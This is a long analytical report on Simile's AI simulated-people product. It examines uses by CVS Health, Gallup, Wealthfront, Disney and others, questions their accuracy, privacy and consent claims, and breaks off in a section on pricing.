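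Clients who want to rehearse particular answers need the less reliable kind of prediction. They can reduce the risk by simulating only one or two exchanges at a time and restarting from an answer the executive plans to give. Park told Huang that there isn't yet a robust mathematical account of which simulations converge, and he called this a research frontier. So clients have no established way to tell in advance how far into a simulated call the predictions will remain useful.

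### Rival tools

Several companies sell software for the same job. Malik compared their public descriptions in August 2026 but did not test the products, and he recommended trying his own company's product first.

| Product | What the company claims | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simile | Simulates individual analysts, predicts their questions and lets executives test replies | "Eight out of ten", with no published method |
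| AlphaSense | One AI tool anticipates questions and another analyzes the themes of analysts' questions | None, according to Malik |
| Q4 | Drafts scripts, anticipates questions and summarizes competitors' results | None, according to Malik |
| AllMind | Builds a book of likely questions with links to its sources | None; Malik says the company did not measure it |

Of the four, only Simile has given a figure for the accuracy of its predictions, and only its description here includes simulated analysts who react to answers. The others emphasize documents. If a tool links each predicted question to a passage in a filing or a competitor's call, staff can judge whether the question is plausible, even if nobody has measured the tool's accuracy. A simulated analyst's reason for a question may be convincing even if the real analyst would never ask it.

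A client can test the tools itself instead of waiting for vendors to publish results. Malik suggests choosing a past quarter in which the company changed its guidance or an important figure and reported after at least three competitors. The client gives each tool only the information available before the call, then counts the useful questions it predicted, the important ones it missed and the reasons it invented. The quarter should be more recent than the model's training data, which could otherwise include the call.

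### Who uses it?

No company has publicly confirmed that it uses Simile to rehearse its earnings calls. CVS Health has come closest, by mentioning simulated analysts. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) names CVS Health, Deloitte, Wealthfront and Gallup as customers using the product "at scale", but doesn't link any of them to earnings calls.

The evidence that customers use the service therefore comes from Park himself. He told Sequoia Capital in June that Simile runs the simulations customers ask for, and in August he told Latent Space that earnings calls were "one of the fun use cases that we also serve". Customers may have good reasons not to discuss it publicly. Analysts might dislike learning that a company practices on simulations of them, and investors might trust an executive's answers less if they knew the company had picked the version that drew the fewest simulated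 follow-up questions.

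## What has CVS Health done with Simile?

CVS Health, which runs the largest pharmacy chain in the United States and owns a health insurer, has given a detailed public account of its work with Simile. It has asked simulated patients why they stop taking their medicine, and has used Simile's agents to prepare a pet pharmacy launch and test messages. It has not published a figure showing that a decision based on the agents turned out well.

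Most of this account comes from Srikant Narasimhan, who runs customer experience and insights at CVS. He bought the product, gave most of the interviews about it and wrote the company's February 2026 white paper, *The Flight Simulator for Management*. CVS is also an investor in Simile. His details are often specific and believable, but he is an enthusiastic buyer describing his own project.

### How the deal began

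CVS already collected 18 million pieces of customer feedback a year through surveys, focus groups and other research, according to CX Network's *How CVS Health created an always on customer using agentic twins*. But most of it arrived after customers had been through the experience.

Park told Sequoia Capital that Narasimhan read the study of 1,052 people and decided CVS needed the technology, because the company could test only a limited number of questions on real people. Narasimhan's cousin knew Park and mentioned that the researchers were about to start something.

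The two sides date the partnership differently. Narasimhan wrote in February 2026 that CVS had worked with Simile for the past year, but Park said "nearly half a year" in the interview published in June. CX Network dates the rollout to October 2025. Perhaps Narasimhan counts from the first trials and Park from the wider rollout.

### 400,000 people or 400,000 agents?

Many accounts of this work cite the number 400,000. In the white paper, this is the number of participants who gave the 2.9 million responses. *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, The Star's reprint of a July 2026 New York Times article, instead describes them as 400,000 "agentic twins", and The Next Web repeated that version.

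CVS's own counts of its agents are much lower. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that CVS was about to expand to 100,000 agents, according to Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by 'the Sims'*. In April Narasimhan told Becker's Health IT podcast that CVS had more than 100,000 and that he hoped to reach 300,000. On 30 July, the day Simile announced its second funding round, CVS Health (2026) announced an award for its "65,000 active agentic twins already deployed". The 65,000 figure may come from an award entry that CVS wrote months earlier, or "active" may leave some agents out. CVS seems to have had between 65,000 and a little over 100,000 agents. With 100,000, it would have about one agent for every 900 of its 90 million customers.

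The 400,000 participants may not be CVS customers, since CVS's figures match those of the public dataset of 210 academic experiments. Narasimhan said in IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* that the responses came from AI-moderated interviews, but he was probably describing the smaller group of people the individual agents are modeled on.

According to CX Network, those agents are based on members of ordinary research panels, who answer surveys and sit for behavioral interviews. CVS adds data it buys from other companies about spending, media habits, internet behavior and search engine use. Simile's software turns all this into a "decision profile" of each person. Narasimhan calls the results representations of real customers. Many of the panel members presumably shop at CVS, but he doesn't say how many, or how closely they resemble the rest of its customers.

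### Why patients stop taking their medicine

CVS's best-documented simulation is about medication adherence, or taking a medicine as prescribed. CVS had learned from earlier research that patients with better pharmacy experiences were more likely to adhere. It wanted to know which parts of the experience mattered most, and for which patients.

The researchers first checked that the agents reproduced adherence patterns CVS already knew about. They then gave the agents representing people on long-term medication a MaxDiff survey, in which respondents see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important. Respondents therefore have to choose between things they might call "very important" if asked about each one separately, such as short queues, clear labels and a trustworthy pharmacist.

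The agents put trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly first, followed by conveniences such as easy refills and pickup. The researchers then asked agents of non-adherent patients for their reasons, and the agents cited confusing instructions, bad service and anxiety over refill timing.

Narasimhan's team already knew most of the reasons, such as the fear of side effects, but he told Becker's that the worry about refills was new. Patients wondered what would happen if they started a medicine and later couldn't get more of it. He told Fierce Healthcare that expecting trouble with refills was enough to stop some people from starting treatment. Patients also felt more comfortable when they had a connection to a clinician, such as a pharmacist.

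A MaxDiff ranking shows what respondents consider important, which may differ from what would change their behavior. A patient can value trust most and still miss a week of tablets because the reminder came on a busy day. If CVS spent money on building trust because it ranked first, patients could be happier but still forget their tablets just as often.

The refill worry could have come from real patients or from the model itself. Narasimhan told IT Brew that people who fill prescriptions answer detailed questions about that experience. If some of them brought up refills, the agents repeated what patients had said, and CVS could have found it by searching the transcripts. If nobody did, the model inferred the worry or made up a plausible one. CVS should be able to find out which, because Narasimhan lists tracing a result back to its data among the advantages of such agents. He says that operational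 data from customers supported the finding, but he doesn't say which data or how strong the support was.

He also has an ethical reason for using agents here. Asking people why they stopped their treatment can make them relive fear or shame, and embarrassed people may give misleading answers. Researchers can question an agent for hours without upsetting anyone. But the agent has only what the person told the original interviewer, and someone ashamed of skipping their medicine may not have mentioned it. When researchers ask about something the person left out, the model can only guess.

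The finding made CVS more confident in the digital refill tools it was already building, and the team looked for ways to improve them. Narasimhan hasn't named a specific change that resulted, and CVS hasn't published figures on whether more patients refilled their prescriptions. CVS could measure this easily, since it knows who picks up their medicine. If it gave 10,000 randomly chosen patients a simpler refill process and left another 10,000 with the old one, a difference of two percentage points in refill rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

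### Medicine for pets

Before the national launch of Pet Rx, its prescription service for animals, CVS wanted to know how to appeal to pet owners. The researchers used the agents to find four insights into owners' emotions and developed six concepts from those insights. They then tested whether each concept resonated with the agents, whether people would share it and whether it suited the brand. Narasimhan writes that this took three days and would normally have taken two to three months.

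He told Becker's that the agents described giving medicine to a pet as an act of devotion rather than a chore. But their responses indicated that an emotional message wasn't enough, and that CVS also had to show it could get prescriptions from vets and understood the drugs and their side effects. The team concluded that its messages needed both elements.

The devotion finding is somewhat suspect, because the Columbia team found that digital twins give socially desirable answers more often than people do, and few owners like to admit that caring for their pet is a chore. An owner who has to give a cat a tablet twice a day might care most about whether the drug also comes as a liquid. The demand for practical competence is more believable because it is less flattering to owners, and it gives CVS something concrete to advertise.

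The work gave CVS a short list of concepts that Narasimhan said had "a higher likelihood of driving prescription fills". This is a forecast. CVS hasn't said which concept it used or how many pet prescriptions it filled afterwards.

### The other uses

Narasimhan divides simulation into four stages. In the first, agents answer questions at a single moment, as in the adherence and pet studies. In the second, they go through an experience over days or weeks. In the third, they talk to one another, and in the fourth, they live in a simulated market or region. When he wrote the white paper, CVS had concentrated on the first two stages and begun to explore the third. It planned to reach the fourth within a year.

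The table lists the remaining uses that CVS or journalists have described. None has a public real-world result.

| Use | Question | What the agents suggested | What CVS did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining about 50 past studies | Which needs of prescription customers are still unmet? | Where needs converged and where uncertainty was greatest; no details public | Chose questions to take back to real people |
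| Customer journeys | How do pharmacist access, waiting times and clear messages affect satisfaction? | Which of these matter most; CVS hasn't said | Not stated |
| Reminders and benefits | Which reminder schedules, educational material and benefit designs make people intend to refill? | Not stated | Used the tests to prepare for pilots |
| Digital services | Does a change work before its release? | No example public | Not stated |
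| Comparison with competitors | What sets CVS apart from grocery stores and mass retailers? | Certain parts of the experience; CVS hasn't named them | Used the results to choose pilots |
| Conversations with staff | How do wording, order and policies affect a service conversation? | Early work; nothing public | Tests changes before staff use them |
| Store layouts and product designs | Which would customers prefer? | Nothing public | Planned the work in February 2026 |

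CVS loaded its earlier research into agents and asked them questions, which Narasimhan compares to a meta-analysis. But a meta-analysis takes the measured result of each study, gives more weight to the more precise ones and calculates a combined estimate with a margin of error. Questioning the agents may be a good way to search 50 old reports that nobody has time to reread. However, it adds no new evidence about patients, and if several of the studies shared a flaw, the agents will probably share it too.

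**Journeys over time.** In these simulations, agents can click through a prototype, receive messages in sequence and "wait" between steps. The waiting is the weak point because an agent is only told that 25 minutes have passed, whereas a person standing in line that long with a sick child gets angrier as the wait goes on. The agent's reaction depends on what the model has learned about how people describe waiting. CVS could test these reactions by simulating a past change in waiting times and comparing the result with the satisfaction scores it recorded at the time. Narasimhan recommends this kind of check, which he calls retrodiction, but gives no results from one.

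**Stores.** Narasimhan told CX Network that people can handle only three or four choices at once, whereas agents can consider 30,000, so CVS can test every combination of possible investments in its stores. Conjoint studies already get around the human limit by showing different people different options and estimating the value of the rest. CVS would still need some human comparisons of this kind to check the agents, because no shopper can rank 30,000 store designs. Language models can also favor a product because of its position in a picture, as the simulated supermarket shoppers did, and tests of store layouts would be especially vulnerable to that error.

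**Earnings calls.** The white paper mentions leadership teams rehearsing investor questions, but only in a general description of what the third stage allows. The third-stage work that Narasimhan attributes to CVS concerns service conversations and what frontline staff do.

### Patients who are hard to reach

Narasimhan often says that access to rare groups is one of the main benefits. IT Brew gives people with weakened immune systems as an example, and the white paper mentions patients with chronic conditions. Narasimhan told Becker's that CVS has to find such a patient only once, because the agent then stays available.

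That saves a lot of recruiting, but it doesn't increase the number of real patients behind the answers. If a condition affects one adult in 1,000, a random set of 65,000 agents includes about 65 people who have it. Even if each agent perfectly matched the person it represents, a percentage based on 65 people would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking the agents more questions doesn't reduce the margin on each answer. To do that, CVS has to interview more real patients with the condition.

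Mistakes are also hardest to notice in agents of rare groups. CVS can check its agents of typical pharmacy customers against years of surveys, but it wants agents of rare patients because it has so little data on them. Narasimhan recommends reporting accuracy separately for each segment, which would show whether the agents of rare patients are less accurate. CVS hasn't published such figures.

### The accuracy claim

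Narasimhan told CX Network that the models CVS uses are "85 to 95 percent accurate". He gave IT Brew the same range and added that the models were being compared with traditional research studies. He didn't tell either publication which measure of accuracy he was using.

The white paper contains two figures that could be the ends of this range, but they measure different things. The 85 percent is the normalized accuracy from the founders' study, which the paper credits to Simile instead of Stanford. The 95 percent comes from CVS's internal tests, in which the simulations replicated "known findings with agreement rates up to 95%". If the range does combine these two figures, it doesn't show how scores vary on a single measure.

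"Up to 95%" gives only the best result, so the other tests could have scored 90 percent or 60. It is also unclear what was being compared. The agents might have reached the same conclusion as the original study on 19 questions out of 20, or 95 percent of the simulated answers might have overlapped with the human ones. The first is much easier to achieve when the conclusions are obvious, such as that patients prefer shorter waits.

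CVS adjusts its agents using old survey responses and the results of past experiments, then tests them on known findings. If CVS uses the same studies in both steps, the agents may only be repeating what they were given. CVS could avoid this by testing only on studies it left out of the adjustment, but Narasimhan doesn't say whether it does. He told Becker's that his team also compares the agents with third-party studies, which would help if those studies weren't in the model's training data.

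Narasimhan's strongest claim is that the simulations "anticipated the direction and relative magnitude of new results ahead of fieldwork". Memorization can't explain such predictions, because the results didn't exist yet. The wording also fits other evidence that agents are better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. But he doesn't say how many results the simulations predicted correctly or got wrong.

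The paper also cites a correlation above 0.9 between the effects in the founders' experiments and those among their agents. That figure comes from only five experiments, and it would be 1 even if the agents exaggerated every effect fivefold, because correlation doesn't measure whether the effects match in size.

CVS has several safeguards for everyday use:

- Each result comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent. It combines how strongly the model favored its answers with how well past simulations performed, and CVS sets the threshold according to how much risk it will accept.
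- Researchers compare the individual agents with a separate Simile model of the whole US population and investigate when the two diverge.
- The agents take in current events. Narasimhan told Becker's that agents of Democrats read Democratic news sources and agents of Republicans read Republican ones.
- Only trained researchers run the studies, because a leading question can push an agent towards an answer.

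These precautions are sensible, but each has a weakness. A confidence score is useful only if results with a score of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time, and CVS hasn't published that comparison. Two models from the same company can give the same wrong answer. The news feeds may keep agents up to date, but Verasight's agents became less accurate when they received news. Giving each party its own sources could also exaggerate the differences between the parties.

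Narasimhan tells his team to investigate surprising results instead of dismissing them, which is good advice. But a wrong answer that everyone expected doesn't get that scrutiny, and language models are good at producing answers people expect. Checking a random sample of results with real customers would catch some of these errors.

Speed adds to the risk. According to Narasimhan, the team can now use the tool in a meeting to show how ten thousand agents answer a question someone has just asked. He describes this as what "ten thousand people are saying". A question that an executive makes up on the spot is also more likely to be leading. Still, the time saved is the best-supported benefit of the project. Narasimhan, who is well placed to know, told Becker's that work which used to take eight weeks now takes 15 to 20 minutes. That doesn't include the time needed to recruit people and build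 their agents, but CVS can reuse the agents in many studies.

CVS and Simile have checked the agents' accuracy, but nobody independent has published a test. The white paper advises companies to "publish transparent, periodic accuracy and bias audits". CVS has mostly announced awards instead. 3BL Media's *CVS Health Earns Global Recognition for Industry-Leading AI*, a company release from November 2026, mentions the agents only in a list of prizes.

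### CVS's own customer records

CVS already adjusts its agents with some of its own data, which the white paper lists as old survey responses, logs of customer contacts, support conversations and experiment results. Park told Sequoia Capital about talks on going further, by using in-house data on a customer base the size of CVS's to fit Simile's model to that population.

It isn't clear whether prescription or purchase histories have since become part of this. CVS Health (2026) announced an award for the agents in April and quoted a judge who praised its "consent based patient data to train LLM models". "Patient data" could mean patients' prescriptions or just their survey answers.

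The business case for using the records is strong. Shopify's simulated shoppers did no better than chance without profiles of each shop's own visitors. A pharmacy also knows when patients collected their medicine, which is better evidence of adherence than what they say.

Consent is harder to establish for people who weren't interviewed. Narasimhan told CX Network that consumers "agreed to share this information when we built these twins", which covers the interviewees, but a customer who picks up a prescription hasn't agreed to anything similar. CX Network also reports that CVS always captures consent for the data it buys, but doesn't report what people were told when they gave it. Someone may have accepted an app's terms without expecting a pharmacy to use their searches to simulate them.

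HIPAA, the main US federal law on health privacy, generally lets pharmacies and insurers such as CVS use patient records to run and improve their own services without each patient's permission, but it generally requires written permission to use them for marketing. A simulation that tests refill reminders looks more like improving a service, while one that tests advertisements for a new paid service could come closer to marketing.

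CVS's technology chief said in Fortune's *Inside CVS’s bold AI health care plan* (2025) that patients should own their health data and nobody else should control it, though patients can consent to its use by others. By that standard, CVS should ask customers before it builds agents from their records, even where the law doesn't require it to. The question of consent may soon apply to more data, because CVS is building an AI health service that it hopes more than 90 million people will use, according to Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026), and it wants rival pharmacies and insurers to share data through it. CVS hasn't said that its agents will draw on this service.

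CVS may get some of the benefit without individual records. If the agents predict that 80 percent of a group will refill a prescription and the pharmacy's totals show that 65 percent did, CVS can correct the forecast without linking any agent to a patient's history. CVS would lose detail about individuals, but many decisions about reminders or staffing depend only on the totals.

Agents built from individual records would also pose a privacy risk. Ricardo Mayerhofer, co-founder of the digital twin company Hopara, told IT Brew that the problem is what a company can infer about the real person, such as their plans or weaknesses. For example, someone could ask an agent whether the patient it represents would seek treatment for addiction. A correct guess would reveal something the patient had never told CVS, and people could keep treating a wrong guess as true.

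Narasimhan describes the agents as privacy-preserving, but he also writes that each has a documented "data lineage", a record that lets researchers trace a result to its source. CVS can remove the names and keep this record, but a list of prescriptions, store visits and dates can identify a person without a name. Privacy therefore depends largely on who may use the record and which questions they may ask. CVS has said that its own researchers run the studies, but it hasn't published rules for either.

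## Who are the other early customers, and what do they use it for?

Simile and its investor Index Ventures have named seven customers besides CVS Health, and Disney has described its own trial. Most seem to use agents to understand their customers or develop products. The best-documented relationship is with Gallup, which presents itself as testing Simile's method rather than buying it.

### Gallup

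In July 2026, Index Ventures listed Gallup among the customers that use Simile's product to simulate outcomes before making changes in the real world. In Gallup's own, more cautious account, Marlar and Ritter describe a partnership in which Gallup is "independently validating the Simile method" to learn where agents predict people's answers well, where they introduce bias and where they don't work at all.

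Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can use a product while testing it. Gallup also helps Simile find participants, and the two companies are building new agent banks together. They haven't said publicly who pays whom. Gallup runs the tests itself, which is better than Simile checking its own work, but Gallup would benefit if the agents proved accurate.

Accounts of how much data Gallup contributes differ widely. Marlar and Ritter mention in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people. The Next Web reported that Simile had teamed up with Gallup to add input from "a few million more". In October, Park said partnerships with Gallup and other organizations gave Simile data from more than 40 million people, according to a Business Insider article reproduced on the job site Simplify. The larger figures probably count everyone on the partners' panels. In August, Park told Latent Space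 that these partnerships "get us to" tens of millions of people, which sounds like the number Simile could contact rather than the number it has interviewed.

Gallup began the interviews in fall 2025. It compares the agents' answers with those of real panel members at the respondent, survey and population levels.

Suppose a survey asks whether people trust banks and whether they plan to buy a house. At the respondent level, Gallup would check whether a person's agent gives the same answers as that person. At the population level, it would check whether the share who trust banks is the same among agents as among people. Marlar and Ritter don't define the survey level, but it may cover patterns across a questionnaire, such as whether people who distrust banks are also less likely to plan to buy a house. Agents can do well at one level and badly at another, so a client needs to know which level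 a result refers to.

The early finding that simulated answers came close enough to human ones to justify more work applies to estimates for the general population. Gallup gave no figures and has not reported how well the agents match individuals or smaller groups. Its next tests cover unfamiliar topics, extra information about each person, and agents that are not updated. They also examine whether the agents reproduce known patterns across demographic groups and whether accuracy is consistent across question formats and answer scales.

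The question about demographic groups matters a lot to businesses because they often want to know about one kind of customer, and other agents made large errors about such groups in outside tests. With a thousand interviews, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population would have only about 100 agents, too few to show precisely what the whole group thinks. But Gallup could still learn whether those agents match the 100 people they are based on by comparing the two.

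A company can ask about a new drink with a yes-or-no question, a five-point scale or a choice between products. In the Colgate-Palmolive study, language models gave much more realistic ratings when they answered in words than when they picked a number. If Simile's agents are also sensitive to format, an accuracy figure from one format may not apply to another.

AIChief's *Gallup eyes simulated responses for future polls* had covered Gallup's announcement by 13 May 2026. About three weeks later, Morris and colleagues cited the announcement in the introduction to their own test of digital twins, which had negative results. Gallup promised to publish its results and any limitations it found, but doesn't seem to have released any further results by early December.

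In the months after the launch, Simile advertised a platform built on Gallup's panel as "empirically validated" and invited visitors to join a waitlist for it, although by Gallup's account validation had only started. The phrase may have referred to the founders' study of 1,052 people, but a visitor could easily have concluded that Gallup had finished checking the agents.

Gallup has also limited its own use of agents. It will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates, or to replace real people in its tracking research, which follows opinion over time. It also promises never to describe simulated results as if real people had been asked. CVS Health's standard is less strict, and its head of customer insights described agents' answers as what "ten thousand people are saying".

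Gallup is mostly interested in using agents before a human study. Agents could help researchers think of hypotheses, find badly worded survey questions or explore how a hard-to-reach group might react to something new. If real people then answer the survey, a bad simulation wastes some effort but doesn't end up in the published result.

Park is less clear about whether agents should replace people. He told Latent Space that clients can now use agents where they used to use human panels, then immediately added that this wasn't replacing human panels, because Simile builds its simulations from data about real people. But if a client puts its next 50 questions to agents and never checks the answers with anyone, the agents have replaced the panel for those questions, even though Simile still needs people to build the agents.

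### The companies on Simile's home page

Simile's early home page quoted named employees at five organizations besides CVS Health, but the testimonials gave few details about the work.

The most specific description is from Wealthfront, which offers savings and investment accounts through an app. Andrew Crocco, its head of user research, says Simile expanded the scope of its qualitative research 15-fold "without losing depth". He doesn't say whether he is counting conversations, customers or topics. For example, a team that used to interview 20 customers could now hold 300 conversations with agents, but if it held three with each of 100 agents, the answers would be based on only 100 real people. His team uses the conversations to find topics for further research, which is sensible because later research with real customers can correct the agents' mistakes.

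Park told Latent Space that Wealthfront was one of the first customers that wanted to test products by having agents use them, instead of only asking the agents for opinions. This required Simile's agents to understand images, and Park said they can also navigate design mock-ups and websites. He said Wealthfront was "very excited about this possibility", but he didn't describe a finished test or a change that Wealthfront made because of one.

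Wealthfront could check such agents against an old version of its app. If 30 percent of new customers gave up on the page that asked them to connect a bank account, but only 5 percent of the agents did, the agents would be a poor guide to redesigning that page. Agents seem likely to give up less often than customers because they have no savings to lose. The Columbia team also found that digital twins were more comfortable with technology than the people they represented.

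SiliconANGLE named Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, as one of Simile's first customers. Raphael James, a strategy and innovation executive at Telstra's joint venture with the consultancy Accenture, praises Simile's rigor and says it has set a new industry standard for quality and validation in understanding customers, but he doesn't mention a project. It is unclear whether Telstra has its own contract or uses Simile only through the joint venture.

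Bharathi Viswanathan, a senior digital and information executive at the drinks maker Suntory Beverage & Food, says the goal is to get products to market faster. How much time Simile can save depends on how long Suntory spends on consumer research. If a new drink takes 18 months to develop, including three months of consumer research, cutting the research to a week would shorten the process by about 15 percent. Agents can't speed up other steps, such as bottling or talks with supermarkets.

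Fabricio Dore, chief design officer of the Brazilian bank Itaú, calls Simile a "game changer" that speeds up product work and helps teams agree faster. Faster agreement is useful in a large company, where designers and marketers can argue for weeks about what customers want. But teams could agree just as quickly if the agents' answers were wrong, and fewer people would then be looking for the mistake.

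The fifth testimonial is from Garnett Station Partners, a private equity firm, which buys stakes in companies and tries to make them more valuable. Loften Deprez, an operating executive there, says Simile is the first AI tool to give the team a new way to understand consumers. Deprez doesn't say whether the firm uses it to assess companies before buying them or to improve companies it already owns. When assessing a company to buy, the firm may not have the sales records that an owner could use to correct the agents, so it would have to rely more on their uncorrected answers.

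It's also unclear how well the agents work outside the United States, where Suntory, Itaú and the Telstra–Accenture venture are based. The founders tested their agents on Americans, and Gallup is doing the same. This evidence is much less relevant to a Brazilian bank studying how its customers feel about a new kind of loan than to an American pharmacy chain. Simile recruits people in many countries and may have tested agents there privately, but it hasn't published results for Australia, Japan or Brazil.

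### Deloitte and the claim of use "at scale"

Index Ventures and The Next Web both list Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, as a customer, but neither describes how the firm uses Simile. When a Latent Space host mentioned Deloitte along with CVS, Gallup and Wealthfront and asked for other case studies, Park talked about Wealthfront. Deloitte might use agents to study its own staff and clients, or to answer questions for the companies it advises. In the second case, Simile's agents could be influencing decisions at companies that don't appear on any customer list.

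Index Ventures says that Deloitte, like the other three, uses the product "at scale", and Latent Space says Simile has run tens of millions of simulations for very large companies such as CVS. These claims are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a simulation. If it means one agent answering one question, a study with 10,000 agents and 50 questions would contain 500,000 simulations, and one busy client could reach 10 million in a few months by running 20 such studies.

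### Finance, entertainment and Disney

Park said in October 2026 that Simile also works with financial institutions and entertainment companies, according to the Business Insider article on Simplify. He didn't name any. Wealthfront and Itaú are both financial institutions, so the ones he mentioned may not be new customers.

Disney is the obvious candidate for the second, though nobody has confirmed that Park meant Disney. In the same month, Disney (2026) announced that Simile was one of five companies in that year's Disney Accelerator, a four-month program for start-ups. Participants receive investment capital and a chance to explore projects with Disney's leaders. Like CVS, Disney therefore has a financial interest in the company whose agents it is trying. Disney hasn't said that it pays for the product.

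Disney (2026), in its account of the program's demonstration day in November, says that Simile is helping it look for ways to make trips to Walt Disney World easier to plan, including through clearer product names and descriptions. The tools are meant to add to Disney's existing research and help teams improve ideas earlier. Disney calls them "advanced analytics and decision-support tools" and doesn't mention simulated people. Cheng (2026), who was at the event, reports in *'Vibe Directing,' Hybrid Filmmaking and Robots* that Simile's team talked about virtual focus groups with tens of thousands of digital twins.

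Product names are good for a trial because mistakes cost little and are easy to detect. Suppose Disney has two possible names for a ticket that lets visitors skip some lines. It could ask the agents what a ticket with each name includes, then show each name to a different group of visitors on its website and count how many buy the wrong ticket or call for help.

The agents may find both names clearer than real visitors do because, like the Columbia team's digital twins, they may have too much knowledge built in. Language models were probably trained on many guides to Disney's parks, but a family planning its first trip may not have read any.

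### Lawsuits and policy tests

No named customer has publicly confirmed using the litigation forecasts or policy tests that Simile advertised at its launch.

Simile hasn't explained whom its agents represent in a simulated lawsuit. A jury trial is the easiest example to imagine, since jurors are ordinary people and American lawyers already pay for mock trials. Simile could build agents of people who live near the court, present both sides' arguments to them and let them deliberate.

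However, a small error in predicting opinions can become a large error in predicting a verdict. Suppose 60 percent of local people would side with the plaintiff after hearing the evidence, but only 50 percent of the agents do. The total variation distance is 0.10, which is within the 0.15 that Park considers strong evidence for a decision. Yet the chance that a randomly chosen jury of 12 starts with a majority for the plaintiff is 67 percent among the real people and 39 percent among the agents. Simulating the deliberations could add more errors, as in a simulated earnings call. Many lawsuits end with a settlement or a judge's ruling, and agents that simulate the public would do little to help predict those.

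Showing that such forecasts work would take a long time. If Simile picked the winner 70 percent of the time, it would need about 40 verdicts to have a good chance of showing that it beats a coin toss. But if defendants win 60 percent of similar cases, anyone could be right 60 percent of the time by always choosing the defendant, and Simile would need about 140 verdicts to have a good chance of showing that it does better.

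Lawyers might get more from using agents to find out which arguments confuse or anger people. This is essentially a concept test, and it could be useful even if the agents were poor at predicting who wins.

Simile offers simulations on its home page of how "customers, employees, or populations" respond to change, so some of the policy tests may concern companies' own rules, such as return policies or office attendance requirements. Companies can check such predictions fairly easily. A retailer that wants to cut its return period from 60 days to 30 can ask the agents how customers will react, try the change in a few stores and compare the results with the prediction.

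Governments have fewer chances to experiment like this, which makes simulation both more attractive to them and harder to check. In June, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Park whether Simile served governments. Park talked about questions he would like simulations to answer, such as why bank runs happen and how countries could cooperate on climate change, but he didn't name a government client. Index Ventures says organizations increasingly use simulations to model whole systems, including competitors and regulators, but gives no examples.

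### Why Simile is holding back from politics

In June, Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile was not necessarily going into election simulation at the time. In August, he told Latent Space that there was certainly demand for political simulations, but that Simile had not yet "worked deeply" in that area. He said a company has to be especially thoughtful about its effect on politics, and that Simile wanted to develop guardrails before serving that market. He hasn't said what the guardrails will be or how Simile will decide they are good enough.

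The same product could serve a political campaign with few changes. One of the Latent Space hosts gave an example from the television drama *The West Wing*, in which a president has concealed a serious illness. His staff want to know how voters will react, so they poll people about an invented governor with the same secret. With accurate agents, they could have asked about the real president without telling any voters. A campaign could also test hundreds of messages on hundreds of groups and look for the one that frightens each group most.

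Refusing to sell to campaigns wouldn't necessarily prevent political uses. In October, Park said customers choose whom they want to talk to and "can ask anything". A company that opposes a new tax on its industry could presumably ask agents that simulate local voters which argument against the tax they find most persuasive. Simile has promised safeguards against misuse, but it hasn't said publicly whether they would block a question like this.

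Simile also has commercial reasons to wait. Tests by Verasight and Pew found that other companies' and researchers' agents were unreliable on many political questions, and a wrong election forecast would be a public embarrassment. Simile's partner Gallup depends on people's trust in polls, and Marlar and Ritter acknowledge that simulated responses could damage public trust. But an election would give Simile a rare chance to publish a forecast that anyone could check.

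### What customers have confirmed

| Organization | Use | Source of the claim | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Validating agents and developing agent banks | Marlar and Ritter; Index Ventures calls it a customer | Early finding, without figures |
| Wealthfront | Finding research subjects; interest in tests of mock-ups and websites | Its head of user research; Park | 15-fold wider research scope; nothing on accuracy |
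| Telstra–Accenture joint venture | Understanding customers | Its strategy executive; SiliconANGLE names Telstra | None |
| Suntory Beverage & Food | Faster product development, as a goal | Its digital executive | None |
| Itaú | Product work and agreement between teams | Its chief design officer | None |
| Garnett Station Partners | Understanding consumers | Its operating executive | None |
| Deloitte | Not stated | Index Ventures; The Next Web | None |
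| Disney | Exploring ways to simplify trip planning | Disney | None |
| Unnamed financial and entertainment companies | Not stated | Park, on Simplify | None |
| Unnamed companies | Litigation forecasts and policy tests | Simile | None |

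## How does Simile make money?

Simile sells large companies subscriptions to its web product. It charges more for larger panels of agents, Park said in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted. Clients typically sign for a year or longer and may be able to choose between levels of service, according to Preqin.

Park said in October 2026, in the Business Insider article on Simplify, that customers could currently ask any number of questions. Clients therefore pay nothing extra for another question, though Simile has to do more computing to answer it. A prompt containing a whole interview and four questions, as in the founders' revised study, uses about 9,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies usually charge for. Asking 10,000 agents 40 questions this way would take 100,000 prompts and 900 million tokens, which would cost $900 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

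Unlimited conversations between agents are harder to offer. Simile has to generate 1,000 answers if 1,000 agents each answer one question, but almost 500,000 conversations if every agent talks to every other agent once. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) lists the cost of such interactions among the industry's main obstacles.

Charging by the agent also gives Simile a reason to sell larger panels than clients need. The Star says panels range from hundreds of thousands of agents to millions, but Park told Latent Space that thousands or tens of thousands can give clients rich insights. A bigger panel helps a client study small groups, but it may add little to a simple comparison of two options, as Shopify found when it used more than 300 agents.

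According to the Business Insider article, Simile keeps ready-made panels for different industries and collects more data when a client wants a specific population. It hasn't said whether clients pay a separate fee for the extra data. This affects how investors should interpret its revenue, because a recruitment fee may not recur as a subscription does. Palazzolo reports in *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* that some AI start-ups have counted one-off consulting fees as recurring revenue, though there is no evidence that Simile does this.

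### What does a subscription cost?

Simile doesn't publish its prices, and no customer has disclosed what it pays. FishDog's *Simile AI Pricing* estimates $100,000 to $250,000 or more a year, but its author, Phillip Gales, calls these figures "educated guesses". He reasons that much smaller contracts wouldn't justify paying salespeople to give demonstrations, and that clients as big as CVS can easily afford these prices. Gales co-founded FishDog, a rival that charges $50,000 to $75,000, so a high estimate for Simile helps his sales.

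A Latent Space host spoke of Simile quoting "millions of dollars of contracts" in boardrooms. Park didn't confirm this or give a figure. The typical contract could be ten times larger than Gales thinks, or the host may have been speaking loosely.

### When are agents cheaper than people?

Simile pays to interview someone once and can then use the agent in many studies. Whether this saves money depends on how many studies it can run before the data go out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

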